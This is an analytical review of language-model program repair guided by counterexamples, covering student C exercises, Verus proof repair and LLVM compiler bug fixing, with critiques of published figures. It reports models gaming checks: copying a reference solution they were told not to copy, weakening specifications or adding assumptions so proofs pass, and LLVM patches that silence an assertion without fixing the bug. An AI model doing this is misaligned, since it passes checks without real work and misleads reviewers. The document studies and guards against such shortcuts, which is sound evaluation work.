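Each program has a 90-second limit. The feedback in step 5 goes only to the model, not to CFaults, so the holes stay in the same places no matter how often the model fails.

CFaults suits beginners' programs because it needs only failing tests, whereas spectrum-based localisation also needs passing ones. *FastFixer* (2024) reports that spectrum-based localisation failed on most of a set of harder student programs. Many of these programs passed no tests, and some tests executed almost every line. FastFixer instead trained a model to rewrite the whole program without locating the fault first.

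However, the solver may have placed fewer than half of the holes in this experiment. *MENTOR*, a follow-up by Orvalho, Janota and Manquinho with the same six models and more prompt variants, explains that CFaults calls the solver only if static analysis finds no simple errors. Static analysers flagged 749 of these programs (see the previous section).

All six models were small even when they were released, CodeLlama in 2023 and the other five in 2024. IBM's Granite (8 billion parameters), Meta's CodeLlama (7 billion) and Google's CodeGemma (7 billion) specialise in code. Google's Gemma (7 billion), Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-3 mini (3.8 billion) are general-purpose models. Orvalho and colleagues wanted models that a university could run on its own hardware, without paying for access or sending students' work to a company. They also compressed each model to 4 bits per parameter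 to fit it on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

### A repair with two holes

This student program, with its variables renamed, should print the largest of three numbers:

```
3  scanf("%d%d%d", &a, &b, &c);
4  if (a < b && a >= c)
5      printf("%d", a);
6  else if (b > a && b >= c)
7      printf("%d", b);
8  else if (c < a && c < b)
9      printf("%d", c);
```

| Input (a, b, c) | Expected | Printed |
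|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | nothing |
| 6, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| −1, 3, 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the reading and printing statements stay as they are, the first test can pass only if line 9 runs, so the condition on line 8 has to change. The second test can pass only if line 5 runs, so line 4 has to change too. Cutting out both lines gives this sketch:

```
3  scanf("%d%d%d", &a, &b, &c);
4  @ HOLE 1 @
5      printf("%d", a);
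6  else if (b > a && b >= c)
7      printf("%d", b);
8  @ HOLE 2 @
9      printf("%d", c);
```

Neither Granite nor CodeGemma could repair the whole program within 90 seconds, even with repeated attempts. Both succeeded with their first answer when given the sketch. Granite filled the first hole with `if (a >= b && a >= c)` and the second with a plain `else`. The repaired program is correct for every input because line 9 now runs only when `c` is larger than both other numbers.

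The program would also pass all three tests with `if (a > b)` in the first hole and `else` in the second, but it would then incorrectly print 2 for the input 2, 1, 3.

### Holes help, but marks and counterexamples mostly do not

Orvalho and colleagues tested prompts with many combinations of information, so we can see what each piece contributes. The next table gives the number of programs repaired, out of 1,431. All of its prompts contain the exercise description and the tests but no reference solution. In the first column, the model gets the student's whole program and an instruction to fix it with as few changes as possible. In the second, a `FIXME` comment marks each line that CFaults selected. In the third, holes replace those lines. The fourth keeps the holes and adds counterexamples.

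| Model | Whole program | Lines marked | Holes | Holes and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 597 | 592 | 682 | 688 |
| CodeLlama | 492 | 481 | 573 | 561 |
| Granite | 626 | 566 | 691 | 681 |
| Gemma | 496 | 446 | 532 | 534 |
| Llama 3 | 564 | 535 | 578 | 591 |
| Phi-3 | 494 | 460 | 547 | 535 |

All six models repair more programs when given holes (14 to 85 more) and fewer when the same lines are marked instead (5 to 60 fewer). The marks give the models the same locations as the holes, so knowing where the fault is can't explain the gain.

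One possible explanation is that a weak model may copy a marked line with little change because the line is still in the prompt, whereas a hole forces the model to write something new. Filling a gap may also be closer to what these models learned in training. The instructions in the prompts also differ, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

When the prompt also contains the lecturer's solution, marks mostly help models repair more programs, including five of the six models when the prompts with and without marks both contain counterexamples. Without the lecturer's solution, marks have the opposite effect in the paper's figures. Orvalho and colleagues nevertheless conclude that marks, like holes, allow models to repair more programs.

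The paper's conclusion that counterexamples significantly improve repair is also doubtful. With counterexamples added to the holes, three models repair up to 13 more programs and the other three repair up to 12 fewer. Differences this small could be chance. When the models get the whole program, three again improve with counterexamples and three get worse.

This is less surprising because the counterexamples give the model little new information. In the classical loop, the checker finds a new input on which the candidate fails. Here the prompt already contains every test, so a counterexample adds only which one failed. The feedback doesn't include what the program printed. A checker that searched for new failing inputs would give the model information it lacked.

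A single counterexample is useful if the model has no other tests. With holes and the exercise description in the prompt, each model repairs 8 to 67 fewer programs when a counterexample replaces the test suite. Granite repairs almost as many programs with one counterexample (653) as with the full suite (691).

Of the successful repairs, 89% came on the first attempt, so at most about one in nine depended on the loop. Successful repairs took 1.14 rounds on average and seven at most. Some of the later successes might have come from simply asking the model a second time. These figures exclude the programs that no model repaired, where the loop presumably ran until time was up.

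### Whether the edits are smaller

The second advantage that Orvalho and colleagues claim for their method is smaller fixes, a claim that Orvalho and colleagues repeat in their later paper on CFaults. They measure the size of a fix by tree edit distance (TED), the count of changed nodes in the syntax tree. If $T_o$ is the student's original program, $T_f$ the fixed program and $T_r$ the reference solution, the score of one repair is:

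$$ds=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\mathrm{TED}(T_f,T_o)}{\mathrm{TED}(T_r,T_o)}\right)$$

A higher score means a smaller edit. If the reference solution is 40 node changes away from the student's program and the fix changes 4 nodes, the score is 0.9. A model that replaces the program with the reference solution scores 0.

The papers add up these scores over all the programs a model repaired, so the sum can grow with the number of repairs even if each edit gets larger. Ten repairs that score 0.9 each add up to 9, and twenty that score 0.5 each add up to 10, although each of the twenty is a much bigger edit relative to the reference. With holes, Granite's sum rises from 512.8 to 539.8, but the model also makes 65 more repairs.

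Dividing each sum by the number of repairs gives an average that is easier to interpret:

| Model | Whole program | Lines marked | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CodeLlama | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Granite | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemma | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With holes, the average edit is slightly larger for the three code models and very slightly smaller for the three general models, so the published sums mostly reflect the extra repairs.

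This doesn't show that holes make edits larger, either, because the averages cover different sets of programs. The additional programs that Granite repaired with holes may need bigger changes. If Granite had edited the original 626 programs exactly as before, an average score of 0.42 on the other 65 would produce the observed total. Settling the question would require comparing the two edits on each program that the model repaired both with and without holes, but neither paper reports this comparison.

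The choice of model matters much more than the choice of prompt. CodeLlama repaired the fewest whole programs but made the smallest edits. Gemma and Phi-3 repaired about as many but made far larger edits.

Orvalho and colleagues also claim smaller fixes than Clara and Verifix, but they publish distance scores only for the language models.

### Copying the reference solution

The highest repair counts come from prompts that also contain the lecturer's reference solution, with an instruction not to copy it. When the prompt already has holes, tests and counterexamples, adding the reference solution raises Granite's repairs from 681 to 876. But 442 of those 876 repairs are copies of the reference solution, with a tree edit distance of zero from it.

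That leaves 434 repairs that are not copies, far fewer than the 681 Granite produced without the reference solution. Since a copy scores 0, the total distance score of 334.5 comes entirely from these 434 repairs, which average 0.77. Granite averaged 0.78 without the reference, so its edits were about the same size when it had the reference but repaired the student's program instead of copying.

A student learns little from being given the reference solution, so these results are hard to count as repairs. They matter for the MENTOR paper's main figure, a success rate of 64.4%, because Granite reached it with holes, tests and the reference solution in the prompt. Without a reference, the best rate for a single model and prompt is 48.3%, still well above Clara's 34.6%.

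To give the model a more useful example, MENTOR also groups correct student programs, picks the one closest to the faulty program, and uses a neural network to work out which variables in the two programs correspond. When the prompt already contained holes, tests, counterexamples and the closest program, adding these variable matches increased repairs for all six models, by 48 to 92 programs. The matches may also make copying easier, because the model can rename the correct program's variables to match the student's. With the matches, Granite's repairs rose from 838 to 901, but its total distance score fell from 172.3 to 165.7.

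### What the system does not check

In AutoGrader, the solver can change only what the holes allow. Here the model returns a complete program, and the system never checks that the code outside the holes is still the student's. Granite produced the 442 copies from prompts with sketches, so it must have overwritten most of the code it was supposed to keep.

The system could easily enforce the sketch by asking the model for only the contents of each hole and itself inserting them into the student's program. This would guarantee that an edit stays within the selected lines, which a reviewer of a larger program would care about.

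Enforcing the sketch would probably also prevent some repairs. As the previous section showed, CFaults can select a line where no replacement gives a correct program. A model that can edit other lines can still fix such a program, but with an enforced sketch it would fail every time. The system would then have to try another diagnosis after a few failures, instead of keeping the same holes until time runs out.

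The other weak point is that the test suite used to accept a program also appears in the prompt, and neither paper describes holding any tests back. A model could pass by treating the test inputs as special cases. The reported repairs are therefore plausible patches, and the number of valid ones is unknown.

There is some reason to think most of these repairs are valid. Clara also accepts a repair if it passes the tests, and Gulwani and colleagues found no incorrect repairs in a sample they read. They attributed this to small exercises with thorough tests. But the result may not apply to language models, which can write any code, whereas Clara builds its repairs from expressions in correct programs.

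A stronger check would have taken little effort. Every exercise in the collection has a reference solution, so the system could compare the repaired program with it on random inputs or, as AutoGrader does, on all inputs up to a size limit. CFaults already uses the model checker CBMC, which could do the second comparison for many of the programs. Either method would also give the language model new counterexamples.

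### Harder programs

The MENTOR paper divides the 1,431 programs into four groups of similar size by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. A function with no branches or loops has a complexity of 1, and each `if` or loop adds at least 1. The table gives the share of programs repaired in each group when the language models are given no reference solution.

| Average complexity | CodeGemma | Granite | Clara |
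|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–2.5 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.5–3.5 | 65.3% | 65.3% | 46.1% |
| 3.5–7.0 | 45.3% | 51.2% | 33.4% |
| 7.0–26 | 14.4% | 17.1% | 10.9% |

Every model does badly on the most complex group of programs. Granite does best, repairing 17.1%, while CodeLlama and Llama 3 each repair 10.6%, slightly less than Clara. Even these programs are short compared with working software.

A language model doesn't need matching control flow, and this does help on programs that Clara cannot handle because of their structure. Granite repaired 290 of these programs, and CodeGemma repaired 270. Both papers give the number of such programs as 738, or 54.7% of the 1,431 in the collection. But 54.7% of 1,431 is about 783, and the published success rates of 37.0% for Granite and 34.5% for CodeGemma also fit 783, so 738 is probably a misprint with two digits swapped.

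The low success rate on complex programs may be due more to the models than to the method. *Peer-aided Repairer* compares two models in the same repair system, which shows the model related programs by other students. On the hardest of the paper's four labs, the system repaired 57.0% of programs with CodeLlama and 79.7% with ChatGPT. Verifix repaired 21.5% on that lab.

Much stronger models are available now, and many could probably repair most of these exercises without help finding the fault. For such a model, the reason to use a sketch would be to keep edits small, not to repair more programs. These experiments did not require small edits or measure edit size on matching programs.

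## Repairing machine-checked proofs with counterexamples

The system for student programs accepted any repair that passed the tests, whereas a formal proof covers all permitted inputs, provided someone has written a complete specification. Proof repair therefore suits the counterexample-guided loop well.

Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust, a language common in operating systems and storage software. For each function, the programmer states a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. Verus then tries to prove that every permitted input leads to a correct result. It usually needs proof annotations, which state facts about the program's intermediate states. In the systems below, a language model writes and repairs these annotations without changing the program.

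### A failed proof of a correct program

This function, adapted from an example by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, adds up the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

```
fn sum_to_n(n: nat) -> (result: nat)
    ensures result == n*(n+1)/2        // postcondition
{
    let mut i = 0;
    let mut sum = 0;
    while i < n
        invariant sum == i*(i+1)/2     // proof annotation
    {
        i = i + 1;
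        sum = sum + i;
    }
    sum
}
```

Verus doesn't run the loop. It relies on the loop invariant, which must meet three conditions. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, write them as follows, where $P$ holds before the loop, $I$ is the invariant, $B$ is the loop condition and $Q$ must hold afterwards:

- Establishment: $P \Rightarrow I$. The invariant holds when the loop starts.
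- Preservation: $\{I\land B\}\;\text{body}\;\{I\}$. If the invariant holds and the loop continues, it still holds after one more pass.
- Postcondition: $(I\land\lnot B)\Rightarrow Q$. When the loop stops, the invariant is strong enough to give the required result.

Each condition is a proof obligation. Verus translates it into a formula for a solver, and the obligation fails if the solver can't prove the formula. Here the third obligation fails, with the error message "postcondition not satisfied". The same message would appear if the program or the postcondition were wrong.

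A concrete state is more helpful, such as $n=2$, $i=3$ and $\mathit{sum}=6$. The invariant holds, since $3\cdot4/2=6$, and the loop has stopped because 3 is not below 2. The function would return 6, but the postcondition requires 3. No real run reaches this state, because the loop stops at $i=2$, but the annotations don't exclude it. Adding the invariant `i <= n` excludes it, and the proof succeeds.

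Suppose the model adds `i < n` instead. The state $n=1$, $i=0$, $\mathit{sum}=0$ satisfies this, but one pass through the loop sets $i$ to 1, which makes `i < n` false. The program can reach the starting state in a real run, so the new invariant is false and the model has to replace it. A counterexample to a proof can therefore reveal a missing fact or, if the program can reach the state, a false one.

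The solver inside Verus rarely provides such a state. Verus removes most of the source program's structure during translation, and its formulas often describe all elements of an array, which solvers handle poorly. For a short function that finds the largest number in an array, Yang and colleagues obtained a 7,083-line query, and the solver returned "unknown". The solver's log gave the array a length of 1,681 but didn't specify most of its elements. Verus's developers have stopped supporting counterexamples because the values were misleading.

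### ExVerus: a model writes the query, a solver finds the state

ExVerus, the system built by Yang and colleagues, works around this by asking a language model to restate the failed obligation as a small problem in the program's own variables. It repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. The model writes a short script for the solver Z3. It may simplify the problem, for example by fixing the array length at 2.
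2. Z3 returns up to ten states. For the function above, one was an array of two −1s with `max` equal to 0, a value the array doesn't contain.
3. If the error concerns a loop invariant, ExVerus checks each state. It copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the state's values, and turns the invariants into assertions before and after the body. Verus must then report the expected failure.
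4. The model judges whether the program can reach these states. If so, it replaces the invariant; otherwise, it strengthens the annotations.
5. The model writes five candidate repairs, and ExVerus keeps the one that rules out the most confirmed counterexamples.

A mistake by the model only wastes an attempt, because Verus still checks the final proof.

Yang and colleagues compared ExVerus with AutoVerus, an earlier system that has a hand-written repair strategy for each type of error, and with a simple loop that returns Verus's error messages to the model. These are the success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

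| Benchmark | Tasks | Error messages only | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 146 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| DafnyBench | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| LeetCode | 28 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| HumanEval | 68 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |

In total, ExVerus proved 229 of the 309 tasks, the simple loop 213 and AutoVerus 197. The paper emphasises the comparison with AutoVerus, but AutoVerus's prompts were written for a 2024 version of Verus. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus's success rate on VerusBench fell from 75.3% on the old version to 52.7% on the newer one. The simple loop is therefore the fairer baseline, and ExVerus's lead over it is modest with a strong model.

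An ablation helps locate the source of the gain. Its middle version gives the model counterexamples but skips the validation and the specialised repair step. ObfsBench contains 266 tasks made by obfuscating VerusBench tasks, for example by renaming variables or adding dead code.

| Model and benchmark | Error messages only | Counterexamples in the prompt | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, VerusBench | 60.3% | 64.4% | 71.9% |
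| DeepSeek-V3.1, ObfsBench | 61.3% | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, VerusBench | 83.6% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, ObfsBench | 86.8% | 85.7% | 90.6% |

Putting counterexamples in the prompt has a small effect, and most of the improvement comes from the rest of the system. Some of the improvement may come simply from having five candidates to choose from in each round.

Counterexamples do seem to help distinguish good candidates from bad ones. Yang and colleagues took 187 proofs with one faulty invariant each and allowed a single round of repair. Of the candidates that ruled out at least one counterexample, 64% passed Verus, compared with 39% of those that ruled out none. The number of counterexamples mattered less. ExVerus repaired 106 proofs with ten counterexamples and 100 with one.

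ExVerus is weaker when a proof needs other kinds of annotation. On VerusBench tasks that require intermediate assertions, it solved 18.2% with GPT-4o, while AutoVerus solved 39.4%.

### TopoVerus: learning to write the counterexample first

Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, diagnose failed proofs without a solver. Their model, TopoVerus, takes a failed proof and its error message, then generates a counterexample, a repair plan and a new proof in one response. Nothing checks whether the counterexample is genuine. The main training reward comes when Verus accepts the new proof, so the model learns to generate counterexamples that lead to working repairs.

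Sun and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They first trained it on 461 worked repairs, for which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written the reasoning with the correct proof in view. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

$$R=S_{\text{safe}}\big[G_{\text{format}}\,(R_{\text{pass}}+\lambda_{\text{dep}}R_{\text{dep}})+\lambda_{\text{format}}R_{\text{format}}\big]$$

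$S_{\text{safe}}$ is 0 if the model changed the program or its specification and 1 otherwise, so any such change makes the whole reward 0. $R_{\text{pass}}$ is 1 if Verus accepts the proof. The two format terms reward the model for writing out its diagnosis, and the $\lambda$s are fixed weights.

$R_{\text{dep}}$ is the share of the reference proof's invariants that the model wrote, multiplied by the share of dependent pairs that it put in the right order. A model that writes four of five invariants and orders three of four pairs correctly gets $0.8\times0.75=0.6$.

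Order matters because a counterexample is hard to interpret when several facts are missing. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a binary search narrows down a position in a sorted array between `low` and `high`. One invariant should state that everything to the right of `high` exceeds the target, but a faulty version includes `high` itself. Without invariants that keep both variables within the array, the model produced a "counterexample" at a position the faulty invariant didn't cover. Once those invariants are in place, the array [1, 3, 5] with target 5 and `low = high = 2` reveals the error, because the faulty invariant requires 5 to be greater than 5. Changing `high <= i` to `high < i` fixes it.

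On 471 short exercises from seven benchmarks, with up to ten rounds of repair, the small model TopoVerus solved 61.6% and Sonnet 4.5 solved 55.9%. More than half of these exercises come from ObfsBench, where TopoVerus solved 69.9% and Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.0%. On 53 tasks from real systems, TopoVerus solved 30.2%, far behind Sonnet 4.5 at 75.5%, and stronger models than Sonnet 4.5 are now available.

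In an ablation of the training stages, a version trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 39.3%. Training on the counterexample format raised this to 50.5%, reinforcement learning with only the pass-or-fail reward to 53.7%, and the ordering reward to 61.6%.

Sun and colleagues also gave the diagnoses to other models, which tests their value more directly. They used the same 118 difficult failed proofs throughout and varied only which version of their model had written the diagnosis. Sonnet 4.5 repaired 37 proofs with the ordinary reasoning, 38 with counterexamples from the version without reinforcement learning, and 46 with counterexamples from the full model. The counterexample format alone hardly helped Sonnet, so the quality of the counterexample matters.

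### When a counterexample adds information

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* has the most controlled comparison of feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, such as stop the blood pump or sound an alarm. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, translated the answers for the solver. Sonnet 4.6 had up to five chances to correct a rejected answer.

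| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final number correct | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 55.4% |
| A bare rejection | 38 | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 52 | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 64 | 98.5% |

About half of the first answers were right in each of the four conditions, so the differences come from the repairs. But the last figure probably overstates how much a counterexample helps repair a proof. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, the counterexample came with a list of its conflicts with the previous answer. Every action in an answer is either true or false, so the model could correct a conflicting action by switching its value. In the proof above, the state $n=2$, $i=3$ shows that something is missing, but the model still has to come up with `i <= n`.

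Counterexamples hardly helped with the student programs, where the prompt already contained every test with its input and expected output. A specification for all inputs contains no such list, and the model may be unable to do the search needed to find a state that breaks a proof. The dialysis prompts also contained the relevant requirements from the start, but the solver worked out what they implied for the model's particular answer.

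The model must also be able to use the information. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) asked two older models to repair 420 wrong invariants each. GPT-4o repaired 6% when told which condition had failed and 16% when also given the values that broke it. Mistral-Large's repair rate rose from 4% to 7%.

Showing the model an invalid step in its own proof may work better than giving it a counterexample. LORIS, a tool by Li and colleagues, prompts the model to prove the failed condition in plain language, turns each step into a logical implication, and uses a solver to find the invalid one. In one case, the proof relied on the claim that a loop running while `j <= m` must end with `j` equal to `m + 1`. This doesn't follow without an upper bound on `j`, the same kind of gap as the missing `i <= n`. With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs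 on 460 C programs. Two systems that rely on counterexamples reached 84.6% and 84.9%, although they differ from LORIS in other ways too.

### Keeping the program and specification fixed

Proof repair resembles completing a sketch in which the program and specification are fixed and only the proof annotations are left to fill in. The compiler discards these annotations, so repairing them can't change what the program does. A reviewer who trusts Verus and the specification doesn't need to read the annotations.

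The system has to enforce this separation, because changing the specification is often the easiest way to make a proof pass. In the example above, adding the precondition `n == 0` would permit only one input, for which the result is trivially correct. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that altering the specification is the most common way for models to cheat, for instance by moving a postcondition into the precondition, so that the caller has to guarantee what the function was supposed to deliver.

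TopoVerus catches this with Lynette, a tool that compares the syntax trees before and after a repair and rejects any change outside the annotations. The pipeline in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* computes a fingerprint of each function's specification and compares it with the original. It also checks for added assumptions, which Verus accepts without proof, and for infinite loops. An infinite loop can make a postcondition hold trivially, because the postcondition applies only when the function returns.

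*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested models without such a lock, leaving them free to edit both the code and its specifications. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 91.0% of the source code and 92% of the preconditions and postconditions. They therefore changed it in roughly one case in eleven, which is too often for a reviewer to ignore. Only 31.4% of the functions passed verification.

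Yang and colleagues also applied the earlier test for a minimal edit to annotations, keeping only those whose removal breaks the proof. They used the test to measure how hard each benchmark task was, but a repair tool could also apply it to its own output.

Leaving the program unchanged has the same drawback as enforcing a sketch, because no legitimate annotation will make the proof pass if the code is wrong. The benchmarks avoid this problem by including only programs with a known proof. A failed search for a proof is also only weak evidence of a bug. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a coding agent working on a 4,179-line file from a cluster controller concluded that the proof was impossible. It found a proof after being prompted to write down a counterexample first, while a second run with the original prompt failed again.

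### Who writes the specification

Experts wrote the specifications for the realistic tasks above, and few verified systems exist to learn from. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) draws its 849 tasks from eight verified projects. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes these as almost all the open-source ones, with under 200,000 lines of code in total. Each benchmark task also includes every definition the proof needs, so the model doesn't have to search the codebase.

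Models can also write specifications, but their mistakes are hard to spot. *LiveFMBench* (2026) lists incomplete preconditions, unsound postconditions and missing statements about what a function must leave unchanged. Any of these can undermine a proof even if the specification looks reasonable. Yang and colleagues inspected a set of automatically translated tasks and found that many had specifications that almost any program would satisfy, so they filtered these out.

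One way to find a weak specification is to introduce a bug into the program on purpose and check whether it still verifies. Suppose a function should return the largest number in an array, but its postcondition requires only that no element exceeds the result. A version that returns a number larger than every element would still pass, so the postcondition should also require the result to be in the array. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes MutDafny, a tool that automates this test for Dafny, another verification language.

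Such tests can show that a specification is too weak, but not that it matches what its author meant. The dialysis study translated each of its 64 requirements into logic five times, and for 12 of them the translations disagreed. For instance, one requirement set an air limit for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another set one for "200 to 400", which leaves the limit at exactly 200 unclear. A model then reworded the 12 requirements until all five translations of each agreed.

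Agreement did not always mean that a reworded requirement kept its original meaning. One original requirement was for a pump to deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The reworded version required "exactly the set rate", dropping the option of a set volume. A verifier could prove a program correct against the new wording without any sign that the requirement had changed, so the study's pipeline returns reworded requirements to a person for review.

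## Fixing bugs in the LLVM compiler with a formal checker

Verus can check a proof only after an expert has written a specification for the function. A compiler's optimiser has a ready-made specification, because the optimised program must behave like the original. A repair tool can therefore get formal counterexamples even in a codebase of millions of lines.

LLVM is a compiler infrastructure for C, C++, Rust, Swift and many other languages. It translates source code into an intermediate representation (IR), a simple language that resembles assembly code. Its middle end then rewrites the IR to make the program faster or smaller. Some bugs in the middle end crash the compiler. Others cause a miscompilation, in which the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that behaves incorrectly.

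### How Alive2 finds a miscompilation

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (*Alive2*, 2021) considered it impractical to prove LLVM's roughly 2.6 million lines of C++ correct. Their tool, Alive2, instead checks individual results of the compiler, an approach known as translation validation. It translates a function's LLVM IR from before and after optimisation into logical formulas, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the optimised version behaves incorrectly.

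The two versions need not agree on every input, because LLVM leaves the result of some operations undefined. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give the example of a function that returns `x / y`. An optimiser may replace it with a function that returns 8888 when `y` is 0 and `x / y` otherwise, because division by zero is undefined. The reverse change is wrong because it makes a defined result undefined, and Alive2 reports `y = 0` as the counterexample.

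This one-way relation is called refinement. If $\mathrm{src}(x)$ is the set of behaviours that the original function allows on input $x$, and $\mathrm{tgt}(x)$ is the same set for the optimised function, refinement requires:

$$\forall x:\; \mathrm{tgt}(x)\subseteq \mathrm{src}(x)$$

Refinement is a stricter check than many of LLVM's own tests. For example, a test for turning a division into a shift might only check that the output contains a shift instruction. Lopes and Regehr ran Alive2 on LLVM's suite of about 22,000 test files, all of which passed LLVM's own checks, and found 27 bugs. The count had reached 47 by the 2021 paper.

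Alive2 is designed to avoid false alarms, even though this means it misses some bugs. It unrolls loops only up to a limit and checks one function at a time. It also stops without a result when the solver takes too long, which often happens with floating-point arithmetic.

### A wrong sign in half precision

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, use Alive2's counterexamples to help language models repair LLVM. One of their examples is a function on half-precision numbers, which are floating-point numbers stored in 16 bits:

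```
a = |x|
s = x if a > 0, otherwise 0
return |s|
```

LLVM removed the last absolute value, so the optimised function returned `s`. Alive2 found the counterexample `0x8001`, which is the negative half-precision number closest to zero:

| | Original | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | −0.00000006 | −0.00000006 |
| `a` | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| `s` | −0.00000006 | −0.00000006 |
| Result | 0.00000006 | −0.00000006 |

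LLVM removes an absolute value when one of its analyses reports that the number cannot be negative. That rule is correct, so the analysis must have been wrong about `s`. `|x| > 0` implies only that `x` isn't 0.

The counterexample doesn't locate this mistake, because Alive2 compares IR and doesn't examine the compiler's C++ code. In a diagnosis printed by Zheng and colleagues, one model identified the rule as correct in principle and flagged the analysis as suspect, but proposed changing the rule anyway. Its replacement relied on the same analysis. Even if such a patch removed the counterexample, other optimisations that use the analysis could still go wrong.

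### The benchmark and the agent

Zheng and colleagues collected 334 fixed middle-end bugs (222 crashes and 112 miscompilations) in a benchmark called llvm-bench. The affected components contain 676,308 lines of code. Each bug comes with one or two reproducers, which are short IR programs that trigger it, and about 722 regression tests for the affected component.

The developers' own fixes are small, averaging 17 lines in 1.2 files, but more than half needed corrections after the first review. Zheng and colleagues call a bug easy if its fix changes one function (255 bugs), medium if it changes several functions in one file (44), and hard if it changes several files (35).

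Their harness, llvm-harness, builds the right version of LLVM, runs the reproducer, and gives the model a stack trace for a crash or an Alive2 counterexample for a miscompilation. The model can search the code, pause the compiler in a debugger, inspect variables, edit files and run tests. The harness can also reject edits to unrelated parts of LLVM, such as the front end, which reads source code, or the back end, which produces machine code. This restriction is far looser than a hole in a sketch, because the model can still change anything in the middle end.

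The team also built an agent for this harness, llvm-autofix-mini, which works in four stages:

1. **Setup.** The agent runs the reproducer and pauses the compiler just before the crashing function or, for a miscompilation, just before the first change to the IR. Reproducers are so short that the fault is usually nearby.
2. **Reason.** The model investigates without being able to edit anything. It ends by naming the lines to change and explaining the cause.
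3. **Generate.** The model edits the code and runs tests, up to 25 times each, and failures go back to it.
4. **Validate.** The harness tests the finished patch again.

The Reason stage acts as the fault localiser, but the lines it selects are only a suggestion, because the prompt for the next stage allows the fix to involve other code. The model can therefore recover from a wrong location, but nothing restricts its edit to the selected lines.

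### How many bugs the agents fixed

Zheng and colleagues tested five models on the 229 most recent bugs. They compared llvm-autofix-mini with mini-SWE-agent, a simple general-purpose agent that works through shell commands. To make the comparison fairer, they gave mini-SWE-agent the reproducer, the counterexample or stack trace, and the harness's test tool. The table shows how many bugs each agent fixed with its best model, judged by the tests alone.

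| Bugs | mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek V3.2 | llvm-autofix-mini with GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (172) | 74 | 101 |
| Medium (34) | 11 | 12 |
| Hard (23) | 4 | 5 |
| All (229) | 89 (38.9%) | 118 (51.5%) |

Almost all of the difference comes from easy bugs. The specialised agent raised GPT 5's success rate from 21.0% to 51.5% but lowered DeepSeek's from 38.9% to 10.5%, mainly because DeepSeek often failed to follow the agent's format for calling tools.

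The team removed the harness's support from the general agent with DeepSeek to measure what the harness contributes. The success rate dropped from 38.9% to 24.0% overall and from 31.9% to 14.5% on miscompilations, but the harness made no difference on hard bugs. The agent could still run Alive2 itself, so access to the tool was not enough to prevent the drop. The team removed the prepared counterexample, the test tool and the final validation together, so the experiment can't show how much the counterexample alone helped.

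These models date from 2025. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, reports somewhat newer results. Its 423 tasks cover all of LLVM and include new features, and the median developer patch has 52 lines. The best single agent resolved 10.9% of the tasks. On average, only 37% of the agents' patches could be applied to the code, and only 22% produced a compiler that built. Pooling the patches from 12 combinations of agent and model, then having a model choose among those that built, raised the share of tasks resolved to 22.0%.

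Both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2, which resolved at most 9.0% of the tasks in LLVM-Bench. The gap between its results in the two studies doesn't measure the value of llvm-harness, because the LLVM-Bench tasks need larger changes and each agent had only 50 turns, compared with 500 in the other study. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better, especially at producing patches that apply and build.

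### Why patches that passed were invalid

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, an active LLVM maintainer reviewed every patch that passed the tests. Relying on one reviewer is a limitation, although LLVM itself accepts changes with one reviewer's approval. The maintainer judged 46 of GPT 5's 118 patches and 33 of DeepSeek's 89 to be valid, which lowers their success rates to 20.1% and 14.4% of all bugs. Across all the models and both agents, the maintainer found only one valid patch for a hard bug.

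Some invalid patches bypassed a check without fixing the bug that made it fail. LLVM's code contains assertions, which are checks that stop the compiler when an internal rule is broken. In one case, an assertion required a certain ordering between two memory operations. DeepSeek added four lines just before it that exit the surrounding code whenever the ordering is wrong. The assertion can no longer fail, but the patch doesn't fix whatever caused the wrong ordering.

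Other patches changed the wrong part of the compiler. GPT 5 stopped a crash by making `FunctionAttrs.cpp` handle an empty result from a function it calls. The fault was in a different file, `ValueTracking.cpp`, so any other code that relies on the faulty result could still fail.

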